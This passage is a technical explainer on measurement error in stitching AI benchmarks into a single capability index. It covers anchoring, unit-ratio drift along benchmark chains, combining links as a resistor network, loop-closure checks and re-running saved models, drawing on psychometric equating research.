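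Researchers can correct for this when they know the error rate. Epoch AI rescales scores so that the highest achievable score counts as 100%, as it did for the first version of FrontierMath. Undetected errors still compress the scores. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* recommends giving each saturating benchmark its own ceiling in the model, because otherwise saturation can look like extreme difficulty in the fit.

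Contamination and training towards benchmarks make progress look faster, while compression makes it look slower. In a real chain, β is the net of these effects and could have either sign. The examples above suggest that values of around 0.1 logits per link are easy to reach, since one percentage point of contamination or a 2% error rate is enough.

### Why the error band widens away from the anchor

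The anchor has no error, because researchers choose its value. A benchmark k links away has an error of τ√k, where τ is the error of one link. An error band around the trend is therefore narrowest at the anchor and widens in both directions. For the sparse chain, the error at each benchmark depends on where the anchor is.

| Benchmark | Anchored at benchmark 1 | Anchored at benchmark 3 | Anchored at benchmark 6 |
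|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | 0 | 0.41 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 0.41 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.41 |
| 5 | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| 6 (hardest) | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0 |

Anchoring at the newest benchmark narrows the error band for the present and widens it for the past, without adding information. The distance between the first and last benchmarks has an error of 0.65 logits in all three columns, because it depends on the same five links. A middle anchor narrows the widest part of the band by splitting the same error between the two ends. When Ho and colleagues refitted their scale with different benchmarks as the anchor, the estimated capabilities and difficulties changed very little.

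The band can mislead readers who want to compare two points on the trend, because the distance between two points far from the anchor can be fairly certain even when both positions are very uncertain. With the anchor at benchmark 1, benchmarks 5 and 6 have errors of 0.58 and 0.65 logits. The first four links affect both positions equally, so their errors cancel, and the distance between the two benchmarks depends only on the fifth link, which has an error of 0.29. Treating the two positions as independent would give the distance an error of 0.87.

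Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that the ECI's two anchors, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, also have no uncertainty, and that the interval around any other model describes its position relative to them. If the index were anchored to GPT-4 and a 2026 model instead, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 would have intervals and the new anchors would not, even with the same benchmark scores. Epoch AI says it may revisit the two anchor values as it adds models and benchmarks.

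Published error bands can also have a different shape because some models have scores on more benchmarks than others. Zhu anchors the scale at GPQA Diamond, a 2023 test of graduate-level science questions. The median standard error was 0.197 for models released in 2024 and 0.097 for those released in 2026, mainly because the strongest models had scores on more benchmarks. Zhu had expected saturation to make the estimates least precise for the most capable models. Zhu estimates the difficulties and slopes of the ten linking benchmarks first and then treats them as exact, so these standard errors probably leave out errors in the links between those benchmarks. They mainly reflect how thoroughly developers and leaderboards have tested each model, and the chain adds further error.

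## How errors in the unit of the scale compound

The running example has so far treated every benchmark's slope as known, so one logit on a test was worth one logit on the next. Real benchmarks have different slopes. Epoch AI, for example, gives ARC-AGI a slope of 0.21 and WeirdML a slope of 0.08. Researchers therefore have to estimate an exchange rate between the two tests in each link, as well as the distance between them. Errors in the distances add up along a chain, while errors in the exchange rates multiply.

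### Converting one test's logits into another's

The exchange rate comes from how widely the shared models' scores spread out on each test. If their logits have a 20% smaller spread on the new test than on the old one, then one logit on the old test is worth 0.8 logits on the new one. The usual estimate is a ratio of standard deviations:

unit ratio = spread of the shared models' logits on the new test / their spread on the old test.

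The three shared models in the first example of a link scored 75%, 85% and 93% on the old test and 30%, 50% and 60% on the new one. Their logits have a standard deviation of 0.75 on the old test and 0.64 on the new one, so the unit ratio is 0.86. The earlier calculation assumed it was 1. The error in this ratio is about 20%, so three models are too few to tell which value is right.

With a unit ratio a and a shift b, the whole link is

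logit on new test = a × logit on old test + b.

To join two links, we put the result of the first into the second. If the first has a₁ and b₁ and the second a₂ and b₂, then

logit on third test = a₁a₂ × (logit on first test) + a₂b₁ + b₂.

When two links are chained, their unit ratios multiply, and their shifts add once the first shift is converted into the third test's unit. Suppose both shifts are −2 and the unit ratios are a₁ = 0.9 and a₂ = 1.2. The combined unit ratio is 1.08, and the combined shift is 1.2 × (−2) − 2 = −4.4. If the true value of a₂ were 1, the combined shift would be −4, so the error in the second link has also lengthened the first step from 2 to 2.4. Battauz gives the same rule for chains of any length, with each shift rescaled by all the later unit ratios.

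*Chained Linear Equating* (Brennan, 2006) writes out the two-link case for two different groups of test-takers. The combined ratio has the first group's spread of scores on the middle test in its numerator and the second group's in its denominator. If the same models supplied both links, the two spreads would be identical and cancel, just as an unusual score on a middle test cancels when we add up distances. With separate groups, each spread has its own sampling error, and both errors stay in the chain.

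### The error in one link's unit

It is harder to estimate a spread from a few models than to estimate an average. The logarithm of a standard deviation estimated from n models has an error of about 1/√(2(n − 1)), or 0.32 for six models. The unit ratio contains two standard deviations, but their errors are not independent, because the same models supply both. A group that happens to be unusually varied will spread out on both tests, and that part of the error cancels in the ratio. What remains is

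ρ = √((1 − r²)/(n − 1)),

where r is the correlation between the shared models' logits on the two tests and ρ is the error in the logarithm of the unit ratio. (This ρ has nothing to do with the correlation between related models' errors.) A value of 0.10 means that the ratio is typically wrong by about 10%.

In the sparse case, the shared models' true capabilities have a variance of 1 and the random error in each score adds 0.25, so the correlation is 1/1.25 = 0.8. With six models, ρ is 0.27. In the dense case, the variances are 2.25 and 0.25, so the correlation is 0.9, and with 30 models ρ is 0.08. The wider spread of capabilities in the dense case helps here, though it didn't when only the distances were uncertain.

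A formula from school testing gives nearly the same result. Zeng (1991), in *Standard Errors of Linear Equating for the Single-Group Design*, studied the case in which one group takes both tests, which is how shared models link two benchmarks. The starting point was a formula that Lord derived in 1950 for scores with a normal distribution. If s is the spread of scores on the new test, and z is how many standard deviations a test-taker lies from the group's average, the squared error of a converted score is

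(s²/n) × (1 − r) × [2 + z²(1 + r)].

The part without z is the error in the distance between the tests. In the sparse case it is 0.083, and its square root is the link error τ from earlier, 0.29 logits. The part with z² is the error in the unit, which grows with distance from the group's average. Dividing the unit error by the spread gives a relative error of √((1 − r²)/n). This is ρ with n in place of n − 1, and it equals 0.24 in the sparse case and 0.08 in the dense one.

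Zeng tested the formula on simulated pairs of 75-question tests, with 500 repetitions for groups of 100 and of 500 people. When the scores were nearly symmetric, the formula's error estimates were close to the true errors. When the scores bunched towards the top, it underestimated the error for low scorers and overestimated it for high scorers. If the shared models' logits bunch in the same way, the formula will underestimate the error for weak, older models, which have to be placed on the scale to build a long trend.

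The approximation is less accurate with six models than with 100. For normally distributed logits, the exact standard deviation of the log unit ratio is 0.32 in the sparse case and 0.084 in the dense one. The approximate values, 0.27 and 0.08, are simpler to work with, but the sparse one is about a sixth too low.

### The unit as a random walk

Unit ratios multiply, so their logarithms add, and their errors add in the same way as errors in distance do. If the errors are independent, the logarithm of the unit does a random walk:

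error in the log unit after k links = ρ√k.

After five sparse links, the error in the log of the unit is 0.60, so the unit of the last benchmark in the chain is typically too large or too small by a factor of e^0.60, or 1.8. After five dense links, the error is 0.18, a factor of 1.2.

In Battauz's simulated exams, the typical error in the unit ratio grew with the number of links. As a share of the ratio's true value, it averaged 6.6% for the two direct links, 9.6% for the four two-link paths and 11.6% for the four three-link paths. Starting from 6.6%, the square-root rule gives 9.3% for two links and 11.4% for three.

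Battauz also equated five versions of a real mathematics exam for Italian high-school students. Each version had only 11 questions, and between 202 and 513 students took it. The direct link from version 1 to version 4 gave a unit ratio of 0.65 with a standard error of 0.10, or 15%. A path through two other versions gave 0.76 with a standard error of 0.29, or 39%. The increase in standard error is larger than the rule predicts for three links of equal quality, so the intermediate links were probably weaker than the direct one.

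### The effect on total growth

When the unit drifts at one point in the chain, the length of every step beyond that point changes. Suppose researchers fix the unit at the newest of the six benchmarks in the running example. The step from benchmark 5 to benchmark 6 is already in that unit, the step from 4 to 5 needs one conversion, and the oldest step, from 1 to 2, needs four.

An error in the conversion nearest the anchor changes four steps by the same proportion. The next one changes three steps, the one after that two, and the last only one. Each step is 2 logits long, so the squared error in the total is

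(2ρ)² × (4² + 3² + 2² + 1²) = 120ρ².

The square root is about 11ρ logits. The chain covers 10 logits, so the relative error is 1.1ρ, which is 29% in the sparse case and 9% in the dense case.

For k links of equal length, the squares run from 1² to (k − 1)², and their sum is k(k − 1)(2k − 1)/6. Dividing by k² and taking the square root gives

relative error of total growth = ρ√((k − 1)(2k − 1)/(6k)),

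which is roughly ρ√(k/3) for long chains. Fixing the unit at the oldest benchmark gives the same result, except that the newest steps are then the least certain.

The next table sets this error beside the one from distances alone, which was τ/(2√k). Both are percentages of the total growth.

| Links | Distances only, sparse | Distances only, dense | Units only, sparse | Units only, dense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
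| 1 | 14% | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 10% | 5% | 13% | 4% |
| 3 | 8% | 4% | 20% | 6% |
| 5 | 6% | 3% | 29% | 9% |
| 10 | 5% | 2% | 45% | 14% |
| 20 | 3% | 1% | 67% | 20% |

As a chain gets longer, errors in distance average out, but the added conversions make the unit error a larger share of the growth. The unit error exceeds the distance error after two links in the sparse case and after three in the dense case. The largest entries are rough because the formula assumes that errors in the unit are small.

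Unit drift can also make a straight trend look curved. In the running example, capability rises by 2 logits at every step. The oldest step goes through four conversions that the newest doesn't, so the measured ratio between the two has a log error of 2ρ. In the sparse case, this error is 0.54, which would typically make one of two equal steps look 1.7 times as long as the other. In the dense case, the factor is 1.2. This drift is one possible source of an apparent acceleration, such as the one Ho and colleagues date to April 2024.

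### Standard errors for a whole chain

Testing professionals have worked out standard errors for chains directly. Zeng suggested that the method used for a single link might also suit chains of equatings, and Guo cites a 1994 paper by Zeng, Hanson and Kolen, *Standard Errors of a Chain of Linear Equatings*. Guo derived a recursive formula that updates the accumulated error each time a testing programme adds another equating. The formula needs only summary statistics from the earlier equatings, so a programme can use it without the original answers. It covers the Tucker and Levine methods as well as the chained method described here.

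If every link has its own shared models, the composition rule gives a recursion of this kind:

squared error after k links = aₖ² × (squared error after k − 1 links) + (squared error of link k at the converted score).

The first term converts the old error into the new unit. The second term is Lord's formula for the new link, and it grows as the score being converted gets farther from the average score of that link's shared models.

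In the running example, an old model that should score 50% on the easiest benchmark has a true position of −10 logits on the hardest. If each link's shared models lie midway between its two tests, they average 73% on the easier test and 27% on the harder. The old model is then 1 logit below the shared models' average in the first link, and 3, 5, 7 and 9 logits below it in the later links. Converting the old model's score to the hardest benchmark therefore requires extending each successive link's line further beyond the models that determined it, and an error in a line's slope matters more the further the line is extended.

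The squares of those five distances add up to 165. Multiplying by ρ² gives 11.9 in the sparse case, and the five errors in distance add another 0.4. The square root of the total is 3.5 logits, or 35% of the 10 logits. The square root is 1.1 logits in the dense case, or 11%.

These figures are higher than the simpler formula's 29% and 9% mainly because they also count the unit error in each link's own step. When the shared models are midway between two tests, half of the step between the tests is measured in the older test's unit, so even the step nearest the anchor has some unit error.

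### Systematic errors in the unit

Overestimating every distance by 5% makes the whole trend 5% too steep, whatever its length. A systematic error in the unit multiplies along the chain of benchmarks, so it gets worse as the trend gets longer.

One source of error in the unit is a difference in noise between tests. The spread of observed scores includes random error as well as real differences in capability. If both tests are equally noisy, the spread added by error cancels in the ratio. But suppose the true spread is 1 logit and, in each sparse link, the random error is 0.5 logits on the older test and 0.7 on the newer one, perhaps because the newer test has fewer questions. The observed spreads are then √(1 + 0.25) = 1.12 and √(1 + 0.49) = 1.22, which gives a unit ratio of 1.09 when the true ratio is 1.

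If the same thing happened in every link, the older a step was, the longer it would look in the newest test's unit, so steady progress would seem to have slowed down. Total growth would be overstated by 20% after five links and 53% after ten. Adding more shared models wouldn't help, because the noise widens the spread however many there are.

The slope of an ordinary regression line from old scores to new ones is the ratio of spreads multiplied by the correlation r, so in the sparse case it would be 20% too small at every link. Equating methods use the ratio of spreads partly for this reason. The joint fit behind the ECI estimates every capability and slope at once, but its slopes still depend on noisy scores.

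### What assuming equal slopes buys and costs

Researchers could avoid estimating units by assuming that all benchmarks have the same slope, as in the Rasch model from item response theory. Every unit ratio is then 1, ρ is zero, and the random error in total growth over five links falls back to 6% in the sparse case and 3% in the dense case.

Real slopes differ from the assumed one. If a benchmark is 20% steeper than assumed, the same capability gain produces 20% more logits, so the steps measured on it look too long. But because this method doesn't convert units along the chain, an error in one benchmark's slope affects only the steps next to it. If the slopes vary randomly by 20% around a common value, the error in total growth is about 8% over five links, and it shrinks as the chain gets longer.

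A wrong assumption can cause less error than a poor estimate. In the running example, the random errors over five links would combine to a total of about 11% in the sparse case if slopes are assumed equal, compared with 30% if they are estimated. In the dense case, both approaches give about 9%.

Assuming equal slopes only works if the actual slopes vary randomly. Suppose each new benchmark is 10% steeper than the last. A steady rise in capability would then produce a larger gain in logits at each step, and the fifth step would look 46% larger than the first. Under the assumption of equal slopes, this change in the tests would look like accelerating progress in the models.

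Slopes can also differ by much more than 20%. ARC-AGI is more than twice as steep as WeirdML, so a rise from 10% to 90% takes more than twice as many ECI points on WeirdML. Assuming equal slopes would count the two rises as the same gain. Costa estimates that reliably detecting even a 10% departure from equal slopes would take about as many shared models as the dense case has.

Ho and colleagues estimate a slope for each benchmark, with a mild penalty on large parameter values. Such a penalty makes the estimates less sensitive to noise but adds some bias, and it most affects the estimates for benchmarks with few scores.

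### The dispute over intervals

Even if the benchmarks were linked perfectly, equal distances on the scale might not represent equal differences in capability. The order of the models comes mainly from their scores, but the size of the gaps between them depends on the curve researchers choose to convert scores into capability.

On the S-shaped curve, going from 27% to 50% is a gain of 0.99 logits and going from 88% to 95% is a gain of 0.95, so the model seems to have improved about equally in both periods. On a *clipped line*, where the score rises in proportion to capability until it reaches 100% and then stays there, the same gains are 23 and 7 units, so its progress seems to have slowed by 70%.

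We can also stretch the scale without changing a single prediction. If all slopes are 1, define a model's strength as e^capability and a benchmark's resistance as e^difficulty. The stitching formula then becomes

expected score = strength / (strength + resistance).

If we define strength as the exponential of capability in logits, the predicted scores stay the same. A step of 2 logits is then a 7.4-fold increase in strength, and the whole five-link chain covers a factor of about 22,000. Steady progress on the capability scale is exponential progress on the strength scale, and we can't tell from benchmark results which description is right.

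When slopes are equal, a gain of one logit multiplies a model's odds of success by e, or about 2.7, on every benchmark. This is a good reason to prefer logits for describing test results, but it doesn't show that equal changes in odds are equal amounts of ability. The reason is also weaker when slopes differ, because the same gain then changes the odds by different amounts on different benchmarks. For example, one ECI point raises the odds of success by 23% on ARC-AGI and by 8% on WeirdML.

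Curve fitting doesn't settle the choice between the S-curve and the clipped line. Ho and colleagues fitted both to their data, using the same number of parameters for each. On scores not used in the fitting, R², the share of the variation explained, was 0.864 for the S-curve and 0.868 for the line. Two other standard criteria, AIC and BIC, slightly favoured the S-curve.

The result is a useful check that the stitching method doesn't depend on one particular formula to predict scores well. But because the two curves tie, we can't use the data to choose between them, and they imply different distances between models. Evidence that both curves gave the same distances would be more reassuring.

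The line and the S-curve probably agree fairly well where most of the informative scores lie. If we match the line to the S-curve's steepness at 50%, a score of 73% is 1.0 logits above the midpoint on the curve and 0.9 on the line. A score of 95% is 2.9 logits above the midpoint on the curve and 1.8 on the line.

The choice between the S-curve and the straight line matters most when the shared models score in different ranges on different links. For example, the shared models in one link might average 73% on the old test and 27% on the new one, while those in another average 95% and 50%. With slopes of 1, the S-curve makes the second step 48% longer than the first, while the straight line makes it 2% shorter. If all the links look like the first one, switching curves changes every step by the same proportion, so only the unit changes.

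### Comparing the scale with task lengths

The other main reply uses a measure from outside the stitched benchmarks. METR's *time horizon* is the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that a model completes at a given success rate, usually 50%. In November 2025, Ho and colleagues compared their capability estimates with the logarithm of METR's time horizons. They fitted a straight line to about 60% of the models and tested it on the rest, and R² was 0.85. The line was

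time horizon = exp(3.69 × capability − 4.58).

In minutes, the time horizon is about 4 for GPT-4 (capability 1.60) and about 180 for GPT-5 (capability 2.65). One doubling of the time horizon corresponds to 0.19 capability units, or roughly 4 points on the ECI.

The stitched scale correlated more strongly with METR's data than most single benchmarks did. Using the logit of GPQA Diamond scores instead gave an R² of 0.75. Twenty of the 38 benchmarks shared fewer than five models with METR's data, and the median R² for the other 18 was 0.62. FrontierMath reached 0.97, but with only about ten models, and Ho and colleagues caution that high correlations are easy to get from so few points.

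The fit to time horizons is better evidence about intervals than a good fit to benchmark scores, because the unit of a time horizon wasn't chosen to suit the benchmark scale. If the stitched scale had severely compressed progress in 2023 and stretched it in 2025, a straight line would have fitted poorly. The fit can't rule out moderate distortion, though, because R² is not very sensitive to curvature. For example, the curve y = x² is twice as steep at x = 2 as at x = 1, yet a straight line fitted to evenly spaced points between them has an R² of 0.99. The scale's unit could therefore drift by a factor of two between GPT-4 and GPT-5 while barely changing the R² of 0.85. A better test would be to fit the early and late models separately and compare the slopes, although each half would contain few models.

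The two measures aren't entirely independent either. METR estimates a model's time horizon by fitting an S-curve to its success rate against the logarithm of task length, so both scales assume a similar relation between success and difficulty.

The comparison also depends on taking the logarithm. By the formula above, GPT-5 can handle tasks about 48 times as long as GPT-4 can, while its ECI is 24 points higher. If the ECI rises at a steady rate, the time horizon grows exponentially. The linear relationship between the ECI and the logarithm of the time horizon gives no reason to call either scale the true measure of capability.

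## How extra links limit the drift

Every chain so far has had only one route from the oldest test to the newest. Real benchmarks often share models with several others, and each extra link adds another route between the same two tests. Combining the routes reduces the random error in distances by an amount we can calculate. It reduces the error in the unit much less, so the unit needs other remedies.

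### Combining two routes

Suppose a direct link puts test C 4.3 logits above test A, while the route through test B puts it 3.9 logits above. The two estimates have independent errors with variances v₁ and v₂ (a variance is the square of the typical error). If we give the first estimate a weight of w and the second a weight of 1 − w, their average has

variance = w²v₁ + (1 − w)²v₂.

The variance is smallest where its derivative, 2wv₁ − 2(1 − w)v₂, is zero. This happens at w = v₂/(v₁ + v₂), and putting that weight back into the formula gives

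smallest variance = v₁v₂ / (v₁ + v₂).

The variances of the two routes combine like resistances in parallel. If every link has a variance of one unit, the direct route has a variance of 1 and the route through B has a variance of 2. The best weights are 2/3 for the direct route and 1/3 for the route through B, which give a combined distance of 4.17 logits with a variance of 2/3 of a unit. In the sparse case of the running example, combining the routes gives an error of 0.24 logits, compared with 0.29 for the direct link alone.

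The weights matter when one route is much worse than the other. A simple average has a variance of (v₁ + v₂)/4, so if one route has more than three times the variance of the other, the average is less accurate than the better route alone.

### Links as resistors

We can treat each benchmark as a point in a network and each link as a resistor whose resistance is the link's variance. Resistances in series add, which is the square-root rule again, and parallel routes combine as above. Barooah and Hespanha proved in *Estimation from Relative Measurements* (2007) that, in a network of any shape, the best estimate of the distance between two points has a variance equal to the electrical resistance between them. "Best" means the most accurate weighted combination of the measurements that is right on average. They wrote the paper for sensors that can measure only their positions relative to nearby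 sensors.

The running example has five links in series, so its variance is 5 units. Adding the four links that skip one test (1 to 3, 2 to 4, 3 to 5 and 4 to 6) lowers the variance to about 1.36 units, if each new link has its own shared models and a variance of one unit. This variance equals the resistance between benchmarks 1 and 6 when every link is a one-unit resistor. With benchmark 1 held at 1 volt and benchmark 6 at −1 volt, every other benchmark settles at the average voltage of the benchmarks it is connected to, because the resistors are equal. Benchmarks 2, 3, 4 and 5 settle at 1/3, 1/5, −1/5 and −1/3 volts. The current leaving benchmark 1 is then 2/3 + 4/5 = 22/15, so the resistance is 2 ÷ (22/15) ≈ 1.36 units.

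Links that skip a test are usually noisier than this. Shared models midway between two neighbouring tests score about 73% and 27%, but models midway between tests 4 logits apart score 88% and 12%. If the variance of a logit score is proportional to 1/(p(1−p)), which holds when questions are the only source of noise, the longer link has 1.9 times the variance. Rounding this to twice the variance gives a resistance of 2.05 units.

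| Links in the network | Variance, in units of one link | Error, sparse | Error, dense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five neighbouring links | 5 | 0.65 | 0.29 |
| Plus four skipping links with twice the variance | 2.05 | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Plus four skipping links with equal variance | 1.36 | 0.34 | 0.15 |

Links that skip two tests would in theory reduce the variance further. But the models shared by both tests would score about 95% on the easier one and 5% on the harder one, and an answer key with 5% errors lowers a score of 95% by 0.7 logits. The extra systematic error could easily outweigh the reduction in variance.

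Links that skip benchmarks also reduce systematic error if their own systematic error is no larger than that of the short links. Suppose every link, short or long, overstates its distance by 0.1 logits. The single-file chain then overstates the total by 0.5 logits, while the best combination of all nine links overstates it by 0.35, because part of the estimate comes from paths with fewer links. If the longer links overstate their distances by 0.2 logits instead, the combination also overstates the total by 0.5 logits.

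The skipping links provide almost no information about the unit. Only models within 0.2 logits of the midpoint get informative scores on both tests in such a link. These models are so similar that their scores differ mostly because of noise, so the ratio of their score spreads on the two tests mainly reflects how noisy the tests are. The skipping links reduce the errors in distance by a third or more, but the larger errors from the unit remain.

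### When the same models supply several links

The resistance rule needs links with independent errors. Suppose the same six models take tests A, B and C and supply all three links between them. For each model, the difference between A and C is the sum of the other two differences, so the direct link adds no information to the route through B. The rule would still count it as a second route and give an error of 0.24 logits, when the true error is 0.29.

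This problem goes away if each model is also treated as a point in the network. Each score is then a resistor between a model and a benchmark, and its resistance is the score's variance. Six models joining A to C form six parallel routes of two resistors each, which gives a total resistance of 2s²/6. Adding B doesn't change this, because by symmetry B is at the same voltage as the models and carries no current. The result is the correct 0.29 logits.

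This version still assumes that different scores have independent errors. Two Claude models that both do unusually well on SWE-bench Verified violate that assumption, and the network would count them as two routes even though they provide less evidence than two independent ones.

### How error grows in a large network

In *Error Scaling Laws for Linear Optimal Estimation from Relative Measurements* (2009), Barooah and Hespanha also showed that how error grows with distance in a very large network depends on the network's overall shape. The variance grows in proportion to distance if the network resembles a line and in proportion to the logarithm of distance if it resembles a flat grid. In a three-dimensional lattice, the variance never exceeds a fixed limit.

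The number of links at each point doesn't determine which case applies. Three of their example networks have six links at every point, but one resembles a line, one a grid and one a three-dimensional lattice. They also note that adding a link never increases the error of the best estimate, so extra links do no harm as long as researchers know how noisy each one is.

A record of AI progress resembles a line because models can link only tests of fairly similar difficulty, so every route from the easiest benchmark to the hardest passes through the difficulties in between. Adding tests in other subjects widens the network and lowers the resistance of each stretch, but if the width stays fixed, the total resistance of a long network still grows roughly in proportion to its length.

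In the running example, skipping links have twice the variance of links between neighbouring tests. If the voltage in a long network falls by g from each test to the next, the link between two neighbours carries a current of g. Two skipping links also pass over the gap, each with a voltage of 2g across a resistance of 2, so each carries g as well. The total current is 3g, so the resistance, and with it the variance, grows by a third of a unit per step. Over 20 steps, including a small extra resistance at the ends, the variance is about 7 units instead of 20, and the sparse error is 0.77 logits instead of 1.29. The extra links reduce the error at every length, but it still grows with the square root of the length.

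### Fitting all the links at once

Researchers have to combine the routes with the right weights to get the accuracy that the resistance rule allows. The simplest method is a least-squares fit, which chooses a difficulty for each test so that the differences in difficulty match the measured links as closely as possible.

*Multiple Link Forms*, a text on the Rasch model, gives an example with five test forms and a link between every pair. The direct link puts form C 1.10 logits above form A, and the route through B puts it 0.90 above. A fit to all ten links gives 1.04. For A to E, the longest distance, the four neighbouring links alone give 1.96 logits and the full fit gives 2.04. If the ten links were independent and equally precise, the full fit's estimate of that distance would have a tenth of the variance of the four-link estimate. The text says that standard errors add along a path, but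 this overstates the total when errors are independent, because their variances add instead.

Fitting a network of tests can also change the results considerably. Engelhard and Osberg, in *Constructing a Test Network with a Rasch Measurement Model*, fitted a network of 20 reading tests that 3,982 pupils in one Ohio county had taken. Eleven of the tests ran from prekindergarten to high school, and the other nine existed only to link them. The new results differed by 0.6 logits on average from an earlier calibration, which had averaged a few routes between tests or used the shortest one. That difference is nearly a third of a step in the running example.

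Battauz measured how much weighting reduces error in the simulated exams described earlier. Exams 1 and 4 had no questions in common, so the shortest routes between them had two links. The typical error in the shift was 0.091 for the best single route and 0.068 for the weighted average of all four routes. The resistance rule predicts a fall by a factor of √2, to about 0.065, because the two shortest routes share no links.

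The gain was smaller for exams 1 and 2, which had a direct link. The direct link alone had an error of 0.071. Averaging it with two longer routes gave an error of 0.066 with Battauz's weights and 0.078 with roughly equal weights. Battauz chose the weights to minimise the combined variance of the shift and the unit ratio, allowing for the correlation between routes that share links. With only 100 simulations, each error is uncertain by about 7%, so the small gain for exams 1 and 2 could be partly luck.

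In the Italian mathematics exam, weak routes added very little precision. Adding the longer route between versions 1 and 4 to the direct link reduced the standard error of the unit ratio only from 0.100 to 0.095. Averaging the two routes with near-equal weights raised the standard error to 0.150.

Battauz also examined the common practice of adding each new test to a pool and linking it to all the tests already there. The result is an average over routes, but its weights depend on the order in which the tests joined, and later data never improve the conversions of earlier tests. An AI index that added benchmarks one at a time would have the same problems. *Multiple Equating of Separate IRT Calibrations* (Battauz, 2016) avoids them by estimating all the conversions together. The ECI's joint fit has the same advantage.

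The information in the scores limits how accurate any fitting method can be. *Limits on the Accuracy of Linking* (Haberman, 2010) derives lower bounds on linking error from standard inequalities in mathematical statistics, and notes that these limits matter most for programmes with a very large number of test forms. Such bounds rest on *Fisher information*, a measure of how much the data reveal about an unknown quantity. The variance of an unbiased estimate can't be lower than the inverse of this information.

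A test of N independent questions provides N·p(1−p) of information about a model's logit, so the standard error given earlier for a logit score is the smallest possible. With 200 questions per test and shared models scoring 73% and 27%, question noise alone causes an error of at least 0.09 logits in each sparse link and 0.21 in the five-link chain. The chain's actual error is 0.65 because models also suit some tests better than others. If these errors are normally distributed, 0.65 is the smallest error possible with those scores, and the least-squares fit already achieves it, so reducing the error requires new data.

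### Closed loops as a test for systematic error

Extra links also let researchers check for faults. If a route starts and ends at the same test, its shifts should add up to zero apart from random error. Gafni and Melamed used such circular chains to measure total error. We can use the same idea to separate systematic error from random error if we know how large the random error should be.

Battauz (2022), in *Testing for differences in chain equating*, provides a formal test for this. It checks whether the shift and unit ratio around a loop differ from 0 and 1, the values for no change, by more than sampling error would produce. A second version compares several routes between the same two exams. Small faults can change a chain's result substantially. In a simulation where each neighbouring pair of 30-question exams had five questions in common, Battauz raised the difficulty of two questions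 in each of two exams by 0.4. This changed the shift over a four-link chain from −0.76 to −1.08.

Battauz then applied the test to mathematics results for 10,029 American students from TIMSS 2015, an international school survey. Its 14 booklets formed a ring, each sharing questions with the next. The shift from booklet 1 to booklet 8 was −0.67 going one way round the ring and +0.29 going the other, with standard errors of about 0.1. The two routes therefore gave opposite results for whether the students with booklet 8 were stronger or weaker. A full trip round the ring should have given zero but gave −1.37, with a standard error of 0.20.

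The probable cause was the position of the questions. The questions that two booklets shared came at the end of the first and the beginning of the second, and students found them easier at the beginning. All 14 links therefore had errors in the same direction, averaging about 0.1 standard deviations of student ability per link. TIMSS itself analyses all the booklets together, which can reduce the effect.

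A loop of benchmarks is a weaker test than this ring. The booklets were all about equally hard, so errors could add up all the way round. A benchmark loop has to go from easy to hard and back, so an error that overstates every distance partly cancels on the return. Suppose the distances from A to B and from B to C are each measured as 2.1 logits instead of 2, and the direct distance from A to C is measured as 4.1 instead of 4. The loop then fails to close by only 0.1 logits, although the chain through B overstates the distance from A to C by 0.2.

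In the running example, detecting a gap as small as 0.1 logits would take about 600 shared models per link. With that many, each of the three independent links has a standard error below 0.03 logits, which makes the gap twice the loop's standard error.

Some errors leave no gap between the direct link and the route through B. Suppose contamination inflates scores on a test by 0.1 logits for each model generation since its questions came out. If the models linking A to C are two generations younger than A, the direct link measures 4.2 logits instead of the true 4.0. The route through B also measures 2.1 + 2.1 = 4.2, so the loop closes even though the trend is 5% too steep. More generally, a loop can't reveal an error that is proportional to the distance a link covers, or one that affects every model equally on a given test.

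The check has to use the links as researchers first measured them. A fit assigns each test a single difficulty, so loops through the fitted values always close, apart from rounding, however bad the links are. In Engelhard and Osberg's network, the loop of links between three of the tests missed closing by 0.139 logits before the fit and by 0.001 after it. They treat the smaller gap as a sign that the fitted values are more consistent, but the fit would have closed the loop in any case. *Murphy's law and one-step (concurrent) item banking* describes a team that checked its links separately before combining them and found hundreds of errors. The errors weren't random, and they pushed results down and distorted the scale. Researchers who only run a joint fit can miss errors of this kind.

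### Re-running old models

Unlike examiners, AI researchers can test the same examinee again years later. *Educational Measurement* (2026), a reference work on testing, lists several ways to collect data for linking. One is the single-group design, in which the same people take both tests, the counterpart of shared models. Another is the counterbalanced design, which varies the order of the tests to allow for practice and fatigue.

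A saved copy of an open-weight model doesn't learn or forget, and it doesn't get tired if it answers each question in a fresh session. Researchers can therefore run it on any two tests, with the same prompts and scaffold, and get a single-group link between them. Re-running models this way can add shared models to sparse links, and it removes the differences in setup that come with scores from outside sources. Because a saved model's capability is constant, if its score on an unchanged test changes by more than chance would explain, something in the prompts, tools or grading has changed.

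Saved models also offer some protection against contamination, because they can't have trained on questions written after their release. If both tests in a link are newer than the model, contamination doesn't inflate either of its scores.

Re-running an old model on a test that is too hard for it gives little information. A score of 1%, such as GPT-4's on OTIS Mock AIME, contains about a twenty-fifth as much information as a score of 50% on a test of the same length, and guessing and format errors reduce that further. Running more models from 2023 on the hardest tests of 2026 would mostly produce scores of zero.

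The models useful for linking two tests are those whose capability falls between them. If the tests are so far apart in difficulty that no model does reasonably well on both, researchers need a new test between them. They can write one now, even for a gap that opened years ago, and run saved models on it. Engelhard and Osberg's nine linking tests had the same purpose.

Closed models run only on their developers' servers, and once a developer withdraws an old version, nobody can add a score for it. Researchers therefore have to collect links through a closed model while it is still available, by running it on the next harder benchmark as soon as one appears. A record that relies on open-weight models for its links may reflect those models' particular strengths and any training towards popular benchmarks.

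### Wide-range tests and shared questions

A test with a slope as shallow as WeirdML's can replace much of a chain. The expected score on WeirdML is about 17% for GPT-4 and about 91% for Claude Fable 5.2, so this one test covers nearly the whole record and directly connects the two ends of the network.

WeirdML has lower resolution than ARC-AGI. An error of 0.5 logits corresponds to about 6.3 ECI points on WeirdML and 2.4 on ARC-AGI. If six models at GPT-4's level and six at Fable 5.2's level took WeirdML, the distance between the two groups would have an error of 3.6 points, or 7.5% of the 48-point gap, compared with about 30% for five sparse links with estimated slopes. Most of the improvement comes from scoring both groups on the same test, which avoids unit conversion.

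The figure assumes one S-curve describes WeirdML across its full range. WeirdML also measures only one kind of task, so a few wide-range tests in different subjects would be safer than one.

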